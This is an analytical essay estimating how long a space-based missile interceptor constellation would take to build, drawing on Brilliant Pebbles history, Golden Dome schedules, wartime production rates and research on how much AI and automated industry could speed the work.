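The Starlink comparison overstates how fast interceptors could be built, because most of an interceptor is unlike a communications satellite. In the 715 kg satellite for a 4 km/s interceptor, only the lifejacket, at about 205 kg, resembles what a Starlink factory already makes. The booster accounts for about 415 kg and the fueled kill vehicle for 95 kg.

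The kill vehicle needs an infrared seeker and divert thrusters, the small rockets that steer it into an accelerating missile. The booster must withstand up to five years of constant heating and cooling in orbit, then ignite within seconds of the command.

Interceptors are also harder to test than Starlink satellites. Starlink satellites are in constant use, so SpaceX soon learns about a faulty part and can correct it in the next batch. An interceptor does its real job only once and is destroyed doing it. Its owner can monitor the electronics in orbit, but testing the whole interceptor uses up interceptors and target missiles. A flaw that appears only in the last seconds of flight could be present in thousands of satellites before a test exposed it.

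Existing kill vehicles are expensive. The latest model used on Ground-based Midcourse Defense interceptors cost about $39 million in 2010, or $60 million in today's money. A complete Navy SM-3 Block IIA interceptor, including its kill vehicle, costs $27 million to $30 million. By contrast, SpaceX's capital spending on its connectivity business was $1.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Even if all of that went on satellites, each Starlink launched that quarter would have cost less than about $2 million.

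Stein and colleagues' best-case interceptor, at $1.3 million, would cost about as much as an internet satellite and less than a fortieth as much as the kill vehicles in Alaska and California. That price comes from 1991 estimates for Brilliant Pebbles, and nobody has built an interceptor for anything close to it. The Pentagon bought the existing kill vehicles in small numbers, so mass production should lower the price substantially, but a drop of more than 97% is a lot to assume. At the $22 million average in the Congressional Budget Office's design, replacing 5,400 interceptors a year would cost about $120 billion annually.

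The likely bottlenecks are the parts that interceptors don't share with Starlink satellites. To maintain 27,000 interceptors, factories would have to deliver more than 2,200 tonnes of booster stages, 5,400 infrared seekers and 5,400 sets of divert thrusters a year. The program would also need enough test flights to catch mistakes. AI might ease all of these bottlenecks by speeding up factories. With present industry, the interceptors would probably take longer to build than to launch. The years counted here begin only once a proven design and a working production line exist.

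### What a part-built constellation can stop

An unfinished constellation has some use, which grows in two stages. In the first, added satellites reduce the time with no interceptor in reach. At Hami's absentee ratio of 248, a constellation of 250 satellites has an average of one interceptor in reach, but sometimes it has two or three and sometimes none. If the satellites came overhead at random, there would be none 37% of the time. With 1,000 satellites, that would fall to about 2%, and regular spacing would reduce it further.

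After that, more satellites increase the largest salvo the defense can engage. The next table shows a buildup of 3,600 satellites a year, which would take every Falcon 9 launch at today's rate, and assumes that nobody attacks the satellites. The last column assumes a 75-second release time and an interceptor that accelerates at 10 g.

| Years of launching | In orbit | In reach of Hami | Missiles engaged, two shots each | Same, slower interceptor and later release |
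|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 7,200 | 29 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | 10,800 | 44 | 21 | 8 |
| 5 | 18,000 | 73 | 36 | 13 |
| 10 | 18,000 | 73 | 36 | 13 |

The defense could counter small salvos first because it needs only a few interceptors overhead to do so, and the satellites provide those few over every country in the latitude band they cover. An adversary with a handful of slow-burning missiles could lose its ability to hit the United States within a year or two of the first satellite launches. Faster-burning missiles would delay this considerably. Stein and colleagues calculate that taking one shot at each of four North Korean missiles that burn for only 100 seconds would require more than 5,000 interceptors, though North Korea may not have missiles that burn this fast.

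A large rival, by contrast, can fire more missiles than there are interceptors in reach. After five years of launches, the 73 interceptors over Hami could each target one of the 110 missiles. If each had a 90% chance of a kill, they would stop about 66, and 44 would get through. That would greatly reduce the damage but wouldn't threaten the rival's deterrent. Waiting longer wouldn't help, because the constellation would have stopped growing by then.

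If a first strike has left only 20 missiles in the field, the defense would be able to take two shots at each before the end of the third year under the generous assumptions. With the slower interceptor and later release, it could engage only 13 of the 20, however long interceptor launches continue.

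## How long past and current programs have taken

The launch and production estimates start from a proven interceptor and a working factory, and no country has either. The United States came closest with Brilliant Pebbles, which it began in 1987. In February 1989, the general who had just left the parent program expected the first interceptors to be ready for deployment within five years. The Pentagon shut Brilliant Pebbles down in 1993, before any of its test flights had tried to hit a target.

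The record of past and current programs can help correct optimistic schedules, but only if we separate the causes of delay. A government running a crash program might avoid delays caused by a skeptical legislature, but it would still face those caused by problems with rocket motors and software.

### A five-year promise

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into defenses that could eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles. A year later the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the research, which was supposed to let a president decide in the early 1990s whether to start building the defenses.

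SDIO's first design, called Phase I, included large "garage" satellites that each held about ten interceptors. One Soviet anti-satellite weapon could have destroyed a garage and everything inside it. The system was also expensive, at an estimated $145.7 billion in June 1987, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993). (GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, was then the General Accounting Office and is now the Government Accountability Office.)

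Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed that each interceptor orbit alone instead of in a shared garage, and carry enough computing power to find a missile by itself. Wood thought manufacturers could make most of it from parts little more advanced than those in camcorders and office workstations. SDIO's director, Lt. Gen. James Abrahamson, visited Livermore in the fall of 1987 and ordered a large increase in funding.

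Wood presented the idea publicly in March 1988. According to *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom 2004), the fullest history of the program, he estimated at the time that an effective interceptor could weigh as little as 1.5 to 2.5 kg and that mass production might lower its price to $100,000. He thought about 7,000 interceptors would make a reasonable constellation, although the worst imaginable attack might require 100,000.

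Abrahamson retired at the end of January 1989. In a final report to the Pentagon a few days later, he recommended testing the concept within two years and said that deployment could begin within five, for less than $25 billion. That April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?*, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that if Brilliant Pebbles failed, the first deployment of any system would slip two years, to after the turn of the century. So even if Brilliant Pebbles succeeded, Cheney expected deployment to begin in the late 1990s, several years later than Abrahamson did.

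The Pentagon then commissioned five reviews in 1989. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found no obvious technical "showstopper". But it listed unsolved problems, including commercial electronics that might not survive nearby nuclear explosions and countermeasures it considered serious. A cost review put Phase I at $55 billion with Brilliant Pebbles and $69 billion with the garages. In 1990 SDIO made Brilliant Pebbles the center of the design and planned about 4,600 interceptors for Phase I.

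### How the dates slipped

The first test flight took off from Wallops Island, Virginia, on August 25, 1990. It carried sensors meant to track the burning upper stage of their own rocket. An explosive bolt fired too early, and the rocket's protective nose covering came off badly and tore out the radio equipment. Engineers lost contact 81 seconds into the flight.

The fault was in the launch vehicle, not the interceptor hardware, but it delayed the test schedule by ten months, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1991). The president was due to decide on deployment in 1993, and GAO calculated that another four-month delay would push the tests past that summer's deadline. GAO also objected that SDIO was about to pay contractors to improve a design that Livermore had not yet shown to work. Overlapping development and testing can save time, but the early work is wasted if the tests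 go badly. GAO had already warned in 1990 that a decision to deploy in 1993 would be premature.

In January 1991, with the Cold War ending, President George H. W. Bush redirected the program from blunting a massive Soviet attack to stopping accidental launches and small strikes. Contractors cut the planned constellation to between 700 and a little over 1,000 interceptors. A smaller constellation should be quicker to build, but the change also led to new design studies. GAO's *Implications of SDIO's Changing Ballistic Missile Defense Architecture*, testimony from May 1991, attributed costly rework to shifting missions and designs.

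That month Brilliant Pebbles entered a 50-month phase for testing prototypes, due to end in July 1995. By March 1992 SDIO had extended the phase by 18 months, to January 1997, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992). The prototype phase alone then had almost five years left, though Abrahamson had said three years earlier that deployment could start in five.

In the same review, GAO examined SDIO's claims that the system would work. All the claims came from computer simulations, because nobody had built a complete interceptor. The simulations assumed that each interceptor would detect, track and hit its target as specified. An internal SDIO team had examined ten such simulations from 1987 onward and judged none fully acceptable as a general evaluation tool.

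GAO illustrated the risk with the 1991 crash of a Boeing 767 in Thailand. A flight simulator initially indicated that a pilot could keep control if a thrust reverser opened in flight. After engineers corrected the software with wind tunnel data, the simulated plane rolled onto its back and dived before the pilot could respond. SDIO's simulations were much less mature than that simulator, which represented an aircraft already in airline service.

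SDIO replied that simulations were normal at this stage and that test data would gradually replace the assumptions. That was reasonable engineering practice, but few of the tests took place. On October 22, 1992, a rocket launched carrying a 30 kg test vehicle that was supposed to accelerate to 2 km/s and pass within ten meters of a target. The booster started to break up 17 seconds after liftoff, and safety officers destroyed it at 55 seconds. Livermore had planned two more flights, but SDIO had canceled them by January 1993.

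### Money, politics and technology

By then Congress had turned against the program. The Missile Defense Act of 1991 set a goal of defending the country with a single ground-based site by 1996. It excluded Brilliant Pebbles from the initial plan but still called for "robust" research funding. At a Senate hearing in April 1992, Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, accused SDIO of planning to spend $2.6 billion on a weapon that Congress had left out of that plan. Henry Cooper, SDIO's director, responded by cutting $2 billion from future spending on space-based interceptors. Baucom reports that these cuts set Brilliant Pebbles back by 30 months.

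SDIO transferred the program to the Air Force in December 1992. The Clinton administration reduced it to basic technology research early in 1993, and on December 1 the Pentagon ordered all work to stop. The Pentagon gave lack of money as the reason and expressed regret, citing the program's progress.

The first test failure caused a delay of ten months, and budget cuts caused a delay of 30 months. These problems also interacted, since a failed flight is harder to repeat when money is short. GAO does not give a reason for the 18-month extension.

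SDIO's planning made the budget problem worse. Its original schedule assumed that only technology would limit progress, but Congress appropriated an average of 29% less than the administration requested between 1985 and 1993. The shortfall was at least 20% every year. GAO criticized the executive branch for repeatedly starting projects as if it would get the full amount. By 1993 the government had spent $30.4 billion on missile defense research under the initiative, including $1.24 billion on Brilliant Pebbles.

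There were political obstacles besides funding. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited weapons of this kind, so the United States would have had to amend it or withdraw before full-scale development. The collapse of the Soviet Union also removed the original reason for hurrying. A state determined to disarm a rival would presumably pay the full cost and ignore any such treaty, so the funding and treaty obstacles are weak evidence of how fast it could move.

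### What the defenders say, and what Clementine proved

Supporters have long argued that opponents in Congress killed a sound program. Cooper wrote in January 1993 that funding, not the state of technology, determined how fast the program moved. He thought full funding might cut the schedule by as much as half. High Frontier, a group that campaigns for missile defense, still cites the favorable reviews of 1989 and 1990 to rebut critics who call space-based interceptors unworkable.

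Their best physical evidence is Clementine, a probe that SDIO staff conceived in 1992 to fly the technology before it disappeared. It launched on January 25, 1994, less than two months after the stop-work order, and carried cameras and sensors developed for Brilliant Pebbles. Over 73 days it took almost 1.8 million images of the Moon. It completed one full orbit without control from the ground, which is how the interceptors were supposed to operate. According to Baucom, all 23 lightweight technologies on board worked.

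During the next part of the mission, a computer malfunction fired the probe's thrusters for 11 minutes, which used up the fuel and left the probe spinning 80 times a minute. It never reached the asteroid it was supposed to fly past.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2023) repeats Cooper's judgment that Clementine qualified nearly all of the Brilliant Pebbles technology for use in space. That judgment is fair for the sensors and computers. But even if the mission had gone perfectly, Clementine would have passed about 100 km from the asteroid, while an interceptor has to hit an accelerating missile. Clementine also did not test an interceptor's booster or its mass production.

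Propulsion was further behind. Most studies of Brilliant Pebbles assumed that the interceptor could add 6 km/s to its orbital speed. Stein and colleagues note that the technology available when Boeing began work in 1987 would have provided 1 km/s, and that the goal for a later prototype was 2 km/s. The vehicle lost in October 1992 was also designed for 2 km/s. A defense against China's Hami field would need about 12,500 interceptors if each could add 6 km/s, but about 101,500 if each could add 2 km/s.

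The defenders are right about why the program ended, but that doesn't show it could have met the five-year promise. In 2001 Cooper, one of the program's strongest advocates, wrote that with full funding and no treaty, the first interceptors in a constellation of about 1,000 could have begun operating as early as 1996. That is seven years after Abrahamson's report. Cooper's estimate also leaves out any problems that intercept tests and mass production would have revealed, because the program never reached those stages.

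Technical problems can cause long delays even for an interceptor that will sit in a silo, where technicians can reach it. Lockheed Martin is developing the Next Generation Interceptor, a ground-based weapon for use against ICBMs. Motor problems delayed it by 18 months, and it had still not reached its design review when Novelly (2026) reported the delay in August in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*.

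### The Space Test Bed

The George W. Bush administration withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, which removed the legal obstacle to space-based interceptors. Its Missile Defense Agency then planned a Space Test Bed to test interceptors in orbit. According to an October 2006 CBO study, described in Via Satellite's *Study Sees $10 Billion A Year Minimum For Missile Defense*, the project would lead to an operational space-based interceptor around 2017. No such interceptor existed in 2017, and none exists now.

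The same study assumed that the Pentagon would field two other boost-phase weapons, a laser carried on a Boeing 747 and a fast ground-launched interceptor. Neither entered service. The study also put the expected peak in missile defense spending three years later than CBO had estimated the year before, because several programs had been delayed.

### Golden Dome's timetable

Golden Dome is meant to avoid the old pattern by making companies compete. The Space Force picked 12 companies to develop interceptors and will pay them prizes as they pass four milestones, up to an expected total of $3.2 billion. In August 2026, Gen. Michael Guetlein announced that all 12 had passed the first milestone, a set of ground tests. According to Arms Control Today, the tests involved moving data from sensors to interceptors and demonstrating propulsion, and the companies did not all have to show the same things.

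Flight tests of Golden Dome's orbital interceptors start in 2027. To pass the second milestone, a company must send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get another $40 million. The final test, planned for 2029, is to find and destroy a missile in flight. The Space Force could then start buying interceptors in 2030, according to *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026).

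The Pentagon says that Golden Dome will reach an initial capability by the summer of 2028 and be complete in 2035. The 2028 stage mostly connects existing systems and comes before the final interceptor test, so it cannot include a working orbital layer. Production interceptors could come in the second stage at the earliest.

They may not arrive then either. Guetlein still requires boost-phase interceptors to be affordable, and in April 2026 he told Congress that companies must also be able to make them in large numbers. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) describes this as a change in tone from President Trump's order, which said the design "shall" include them. The magazine also found that the $1.39 billion requested for "space-based interceptors" in fiscal 2027 would pay for a communications network, not the interceptors.

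The budget dispute also seems to resemble those over earlier programs. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $398 million for Golden Dome through the regular budget and another $17.1 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass spending without the other party. The Senate majority leader indicated in September that a reconciliation bill was unlikely. Novelly (2026) reported in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* that Guetlein had already warned in August that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made funding a priority.

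In November, Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular request instead, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). They also asked for an independent cost estimate because CBO's estimate is far above the program's own figure of $185 billion over ten years. If their bill became law, Golden Dome would get about 44% less than it requested. The largest shortfall in any year of Reagan's initiative through 1993 was 36%.

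The shortage has not stopped work so far. Marcia Holmes, the program's deputy director, said in November that temporary funding rules were not a concern because Congress had provided nearly $25 billion the year before. She said the office had committed all its available money and was on course for 2028.

### A corrected build time

Golden Dome's plan allows about five years from the president's order in January 2025 to the first purchase of interceptors, if every test succeeds on time. Cooper's best case for Brilliant Pebbles was seven years to first operation. Five to seven years is therefore a reasonable estimate for development with steady funding and few failures. A setback like the one in the Next Generation Interceptor program would add more than a year.

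Filling the orbits would then take three to five years, with a large increase in launches and production. Together, the two stages would take eight to twelve years for a constellation of about 27,000 interceptors, without help from advanced AI. Overlapping the stages could save some time, but it would risk filling the orbits with faulty interceptors.

An older program suggests that eight years is not a pessimistic estimate. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced a ground-based defense with 17 sites, using radars and interceptors already in development. After a change of mission and a treaty, one site became fully operational in October 1975. The government deactivated it four months later because it judged the site too expensive to run against Soviet missiles that now carried several warheads each.

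| Goal | Date of forecast | Promised date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant Pebbles: first deployment | February 1989 | By early 1994 | Stop-work order in December 1993 |
| Phase I: presidential decision on deployment | 1990 | 1993 | Postponed; the system was never built |
| Brilliant Pebbles: end of prototype phase | May 1991 | July 1995 | Extended to January 1997, then abandoned |
| Single ground-based site in North Dakota | Late 1991 | 1996 | Planned date had moved to 2004 by July 1993 |
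| Space Test Bed: operational interceptor | October 2006 | Around 2017 | None built |
| Golden Dome: interceptor flight tests | August 2026 | From 2027 | Pending |
| Golden Dome: initial capability, mainly existing systems | November 2026 | Summer 2028 | Pending |
| Golden Dome: final interceptor test | August 2026 | 2029 | Pending |
| Golden Dome: first purchase of interceptors | August 2026 | From 2030 | Conditional on cost |
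| Golden Dome: completion | November 2026 | 2035 | Pending |

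## How much AI could shorten the build

Without advanced AI, a constellation of about 27,000 interceptors would take eight to twelve years. A ten-year schedule would have three years to design the interceptor, three to test it, one to build the factories, and three to make and launch the satellites. The last stage includes checkout, when operators switch on each new satellite, calibrate its sensors and connect it to the network.

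The table shows what happens if AI speeds up every stage, but by different amounts. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Years without advanced AI | Years with it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | 0.3 | 10 times |
| Testing | 3 | 1.5 | 2 times |
| Factory construction | 1 | 0.75 | 1.3 times |
| Production, launch and checkout | 3 | 0.75 | 4 times |
| Total | 10 | 3.3 | 3 times |

In this scenario, AI makes design ten times as fast but the whole build only three times as fast. Testing's share of the schedule rises from 30% to 45%. If AI cut design time to almost nothing and changed nothing else, the build would still take seven years.

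### What coding agents have sped up so far

Much of the design work is software, including guidance, simulation and battle management, and AI's effect is easiest to measure in software. For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI studied its own researchers' use of coding agents. In October, agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

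Completing tasks faster doesn't necessarily speed up whole projects by as much. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents led firms to write 30% more lines of code, but the number of finished jobs rose by 12% at most and may not have risen at all. The extra code piled up at review, where colleagues check each change before it goes into use. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

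The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern with larger numbers, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

If an interceptor's designers got the same 30% gain in finished work, design would take 2.3 years instead of three, and the whole build 9.3 years instead of ten. A 30% gain is probably too low as a forecast, because Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026 and OpenAI's agents have improved a lot since then. AI may also take over the reviewing. But a tenfold speed-up would need AI that reliably checks its own work and can design rocket motors, thrusters and infrared seekers, which are harder to check on a computer than code.

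### Why testing shrinks least

An interceptor design eventually has to be tested in flight. Suppose the test program consists of 12 flights in consecutive 13-week rounds, which take three years in total. In each round, engineers spend seven weeks working out what happened and correcting the design. Preparing the next interceptor, the target missile and the test range takes the other six.

Now suppose AI analyzes the data and corrects the design in half a week, while the physical preparation still takes six weeks. Each round then takes six and a half weeks, and the program takes a year and a half. Even if the analysis took no time, the 12 flights would need almost 17 months.

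The program could fly several interceptors at once, which would help if they tested unrelated things. But engineers can't test a fix until they have seen the failure it addresses. AI-run workshops could also prepare test vehicles faster, which might save more time than better analysis would.

Testing for aging is harder to speed up. An interceptor has to work after up to five years in orbit, and the only full test of whether it works after two years is to leave one in orbit that long and then fire it. On the ground, engineers can imitate some of the wear by repeatedly heating and cooling the parts, but they have to know which kinds of wear matter.

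AI could run far more simulations than the Brilliant Pebbles team did, and it could help engineers choose the most informative test flights so that they need fewer. But simulations couldn't replace flights entirely, because more computing doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how a motor behaves after years in the cold of space.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a similar problem in medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. The paper also considers whether the trials themselves can become faster, for example by doing more of the testing on computers. The same question applies to interceptors, and a determined government has an advantage over a drug company. It can waive its own procurement rules, give the program first use of test ranges and accept more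 failed flights. These steps could save a good deal of time, but an estimate that halves the testing stage may already include all of them.

### Factories and wartime production

The best recent study of how fast industry can respond to sudden demand is about robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted as many as possible. They assumed ordinary human managers and workers would run the expansion, so their estimates are a useful baseline for industry without advanced AI.

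Building a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months, or six to nine if cost is not a constraint. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though American manufacturers can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. The one-year factory stage in the example is therefore already optimistic for the United States unless it converts existing plants. Cutting the stage to nine months would match the faster Chinese projects and require no new technology.

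For production, Denain and Rivière looked at how quickly output grew before and after a sudden shock, usually a war. The last column of the table applies each wartime growth rate to interceptors. It assumes that factories make 500 in the first year, that output then grows by the same factor every year, and that each interceptor lasts five years.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Years to reach 27,000 interceptors |
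|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 3.3 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 3.3 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 4.3 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 6.1 |
| US and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 7.0 |
| Small piloted attack drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 11.3 |

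If the program starts from a small production line, the three-year production stage in the ten-year schedule is about as fast as the best wartime cases. If factories instead made 5,000 interceptors in the first year and output then grew as American fighter production did, the constellation would be full in 2.2 years.

Building it in nine months would be much harder. Almost from the day they opened, factories would have to make interceptors at a rate of 36,000 a year, more than ten times the rate at which SpaceX now adds satellites to Starlink. Launching them would take about 200 full Starship flights, or five a week. AI could help inspect rockets and schedule flights, but SpaceX would still need enough launch pads, propellant and vehicles.

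Specialized parts may limit production more than assembly does. Denain and Rivière found that the world already makes enough cameras, batteries and bearings for a hundredfold increase in robots. The exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if humanoid robot makers bought every reducer now produced, they could build only about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could plausibly grow 10 to 30 times in about three years if demand surged, partly because the factories don't need clean rooms.

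The equivalent part in an interceptor is probably the infrared seeker. Its detector is a semiconductor device, so it has to be made in a clean room, and the military market for these seekers is small. If seekers took as long to scale up as reducers, the production stage could not shrink to nine months unless the government started building the seeker factories years earlier, before testing ended.

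### The industrial explosion

The case for much faster production rests on AI replacing the workers. An industrial explosion is rapid compounding growth in physical production once machines run by AI can build more such machines. Davidson and Hadshar described how it might unfold in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They divide it into three stages:

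- **AI-directed human labor.** People still do the physical work, but AI plans it and advises each worker in real time, perhaps through a camera and an earpiece.
- **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots do the physical work, including making more robots.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things from the bottom up, and since small things can reproduce faster than large ones, growth speeds up again.

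AI-directed labor matters most for a build in the next decade because it needs no new robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs. They base the tripling on the gap between the best firms and the average one.

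An interceptor program would gain less from AI than the economy as a whole. Its contractors would presumably include SpaceX, which already builds satellites and rockets faster than anyone else, so bringing firms up to the standard of the best would help the program little. Extra workers would speed up assembly but not motor tests.

Robot factories could eventually do much more. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year at first, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. One of their methods starts from US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth, and they expect better management by AI to shorten that.

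### How Binder's calculation works

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) made a much more detailed estimate using the US government's input-output tables. These record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. Other tables record the buildings and machines each industry needs and how quickly they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and military planners later used it to study how fast industry could mobilize.

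Binder replaces every worker in the tables with robots and computers. He then assumes that industry reinvests everything it doesn't use up, and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together. With a single industry, the calculation would be:

growth rate = (output − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out capital) ÷ capital

Suppose an industry needs $0.80 of buildings and machines to make $1.00 of goods a year. It uses $0.45 of those goods as inputs and $0.08 to replace worn-out machines. If it invests the remaining $0.47, it grows at a rate of 0.47 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.59 a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in 0.69 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.2 years. These inputs are invented, but the answer is close to Binder's. The real calculation covers all the industries together, because a machine shop can't expand unless steel and electricity production do too.

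Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the complications one at a time. The table shows his results for factories that run 24 hours a day except for normal downtime.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years |
| Plus more expensive mining and energy | 1.0 years |
| Plus delays in construction and installation | 1.2 years |
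| Plus consumption by people | 2.2 years |

Robots make little difference to the result. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker day and night pays for itself in about six weeks. The economy grows faster mainly because it can reinvest more. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and there would be little point in building many more factories without people to work in them.

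Binder's one-year figure describes an economy already arranged for growth, which today's is not. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output, compared with 17% in the fastest-growing mix. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the transition, measuring the economy's size by its energy production. With realistic construction delays and saving, the first doubling takes four to five years and the second takes about half as long.

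Binder holds technology fixed apart from the automation itself, which makes the estimate conservative. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets factories change their methods to suit robots and gets doubling times of four to eight months. But he also makes a very large assumption that AI can do every job a person can do remotely, and can control robots well enough to do the physical jobs too. In reply to comments, he confirmed that he assumes the research needed to create such workers is already done. One commenter thought advanced chips might delay the growth because it is so hard to make more of them. Binder doubted it, since chips are a small part of the capital needed, but he had not studied it in detail.

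Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables are good evidence of what automated factories could do but contain no information about when anyone will have them.

Binder disagrees with Denain and Rivière less than their headlines suggest. Denain and Rivière think the world could plausibly make five to ten million humanoid robots a year three years after a demand shock, while Binder's model has more than 20 million robots in existence after about four years. The big difference comes later, when robots build more robots, a stage Denain and Rivière mostly leave out.

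### Does the constellation need an industrial explosion?

The constellation is small by industrial standards, so the economy's doubling time is a poor guide to how long it would take to build. It would weigh 20,000 tonnes, roughly as much as 12,000 cars. Even at the Congressional Budget Office's average price, the first full set of interceptors would cost about $600 billion, or around 2% of what the United States produces in a year. The government could draw the resources from existing industry without waiting for energy production to double.

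It would instead need a few specialized industries to expand very fast. Binder's model is more favorable to the builder here, since machinery and metals double within months of full automation. Energy takes years to double because the industry is already large and power plants are expensive. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck on growth, but an interceptor factory would use very little of the country's electricity.

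The short schedule needs robots that can build and run unfamiliar production lines, make the specialized parts, and keep rockets flying several times a week, but it doesn't need an economy that has already doubled. If AI were brilliant at engineering but had to rely on today's factories, the schedule would be different, as the third row of this table shows.

| AI available | Design | Testing | Factories | Production and launch | Total years |
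|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Coding tools that raise finished design work by 30% | 2.3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9.3 |
| AI that does the engineering, with today's industry | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 5.8 |
| The same AI, with highly automated industry | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.3 |

The second row is closest to what researchers have measured. The third requires much more capable AI, which could arrive during a build that started now if the agents keep improving at their current rate. The fourth requires a robotics industry that does not exist.

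### How much institutions would slow it down

Even the third row assumes that the organizations involved change as fast as the technology. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the broader case and compares AI to electricity and the internet. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its progress on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

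An interceptor program involves a lot of open-ended work. Someone has to decide what the system is for, divide the work among rival contractors, and judge whether a strange test result was a one-off or reveals a real flaw. Changes of mission delayed Brilliant Pebbles, and faster engineering would not have made up the lost time.

Binder has two replies to arguments of this kind. The first is that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more people, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks can do the remaining one. This applies to the quantity of goods, but it doesn't help much with a schedule, because safety officers can't approve a flight until the previous one has taken place, however many officers there are.

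He also argues that slow adoption would only delay the explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He is right about the economy's long-run growth, but a few years could decide a race with a rival. If reorganizing the government and its contractors added two years to the 3.3-year schedule, the build would take about 60% longer.

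A crash program would avoid some of this delay. The government would be the only customer and could write its own rules, and a determined president could settle many disputes in a day. The program would still have to rely largely on the industry that existed when it started. In August 2026, Binder judged that AI systems were not close to doing everything a skilled employee can. A state that waited for automated factories could build the constellation faster, but if its rivals could see what it was waiting for, they could use the years of waiting to respond.

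## How fast a rival can add missiles and warheads

A rival's simplest response to an orbital defense is to build more missiles, and China's expansion since 2020 is the best recent evidence of how fast a rival can do that. In about five years, China increased its ICBMs from roughly 100 to 400 and tripled its warheads.

A boost-phase defense has to hit missiles, so its size depends on how many are launched together, not on how many warheads each one carries. Stein and colleagues expect Russia to deploy its new Sarmat missile at two bases, which have 62 silos in total. With ten warheads on each missile, the bases would hold 620 warheads, about as many as China's whole arsenal, but the interceptors would have only 62 targets. The number of warheads matters if a missile gets through, because one carrying ten could hit several cities.

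### Counting China's warheads

*Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* is the US Department of Defense's latest annual report to Congress. The department has access to secret intelligence but rarely publishes the evidence behind its numbers.

| Pentagon report | Estimate of China's warheads | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within a decade |
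| 2021 | – | 700 by 2027, perhaps 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
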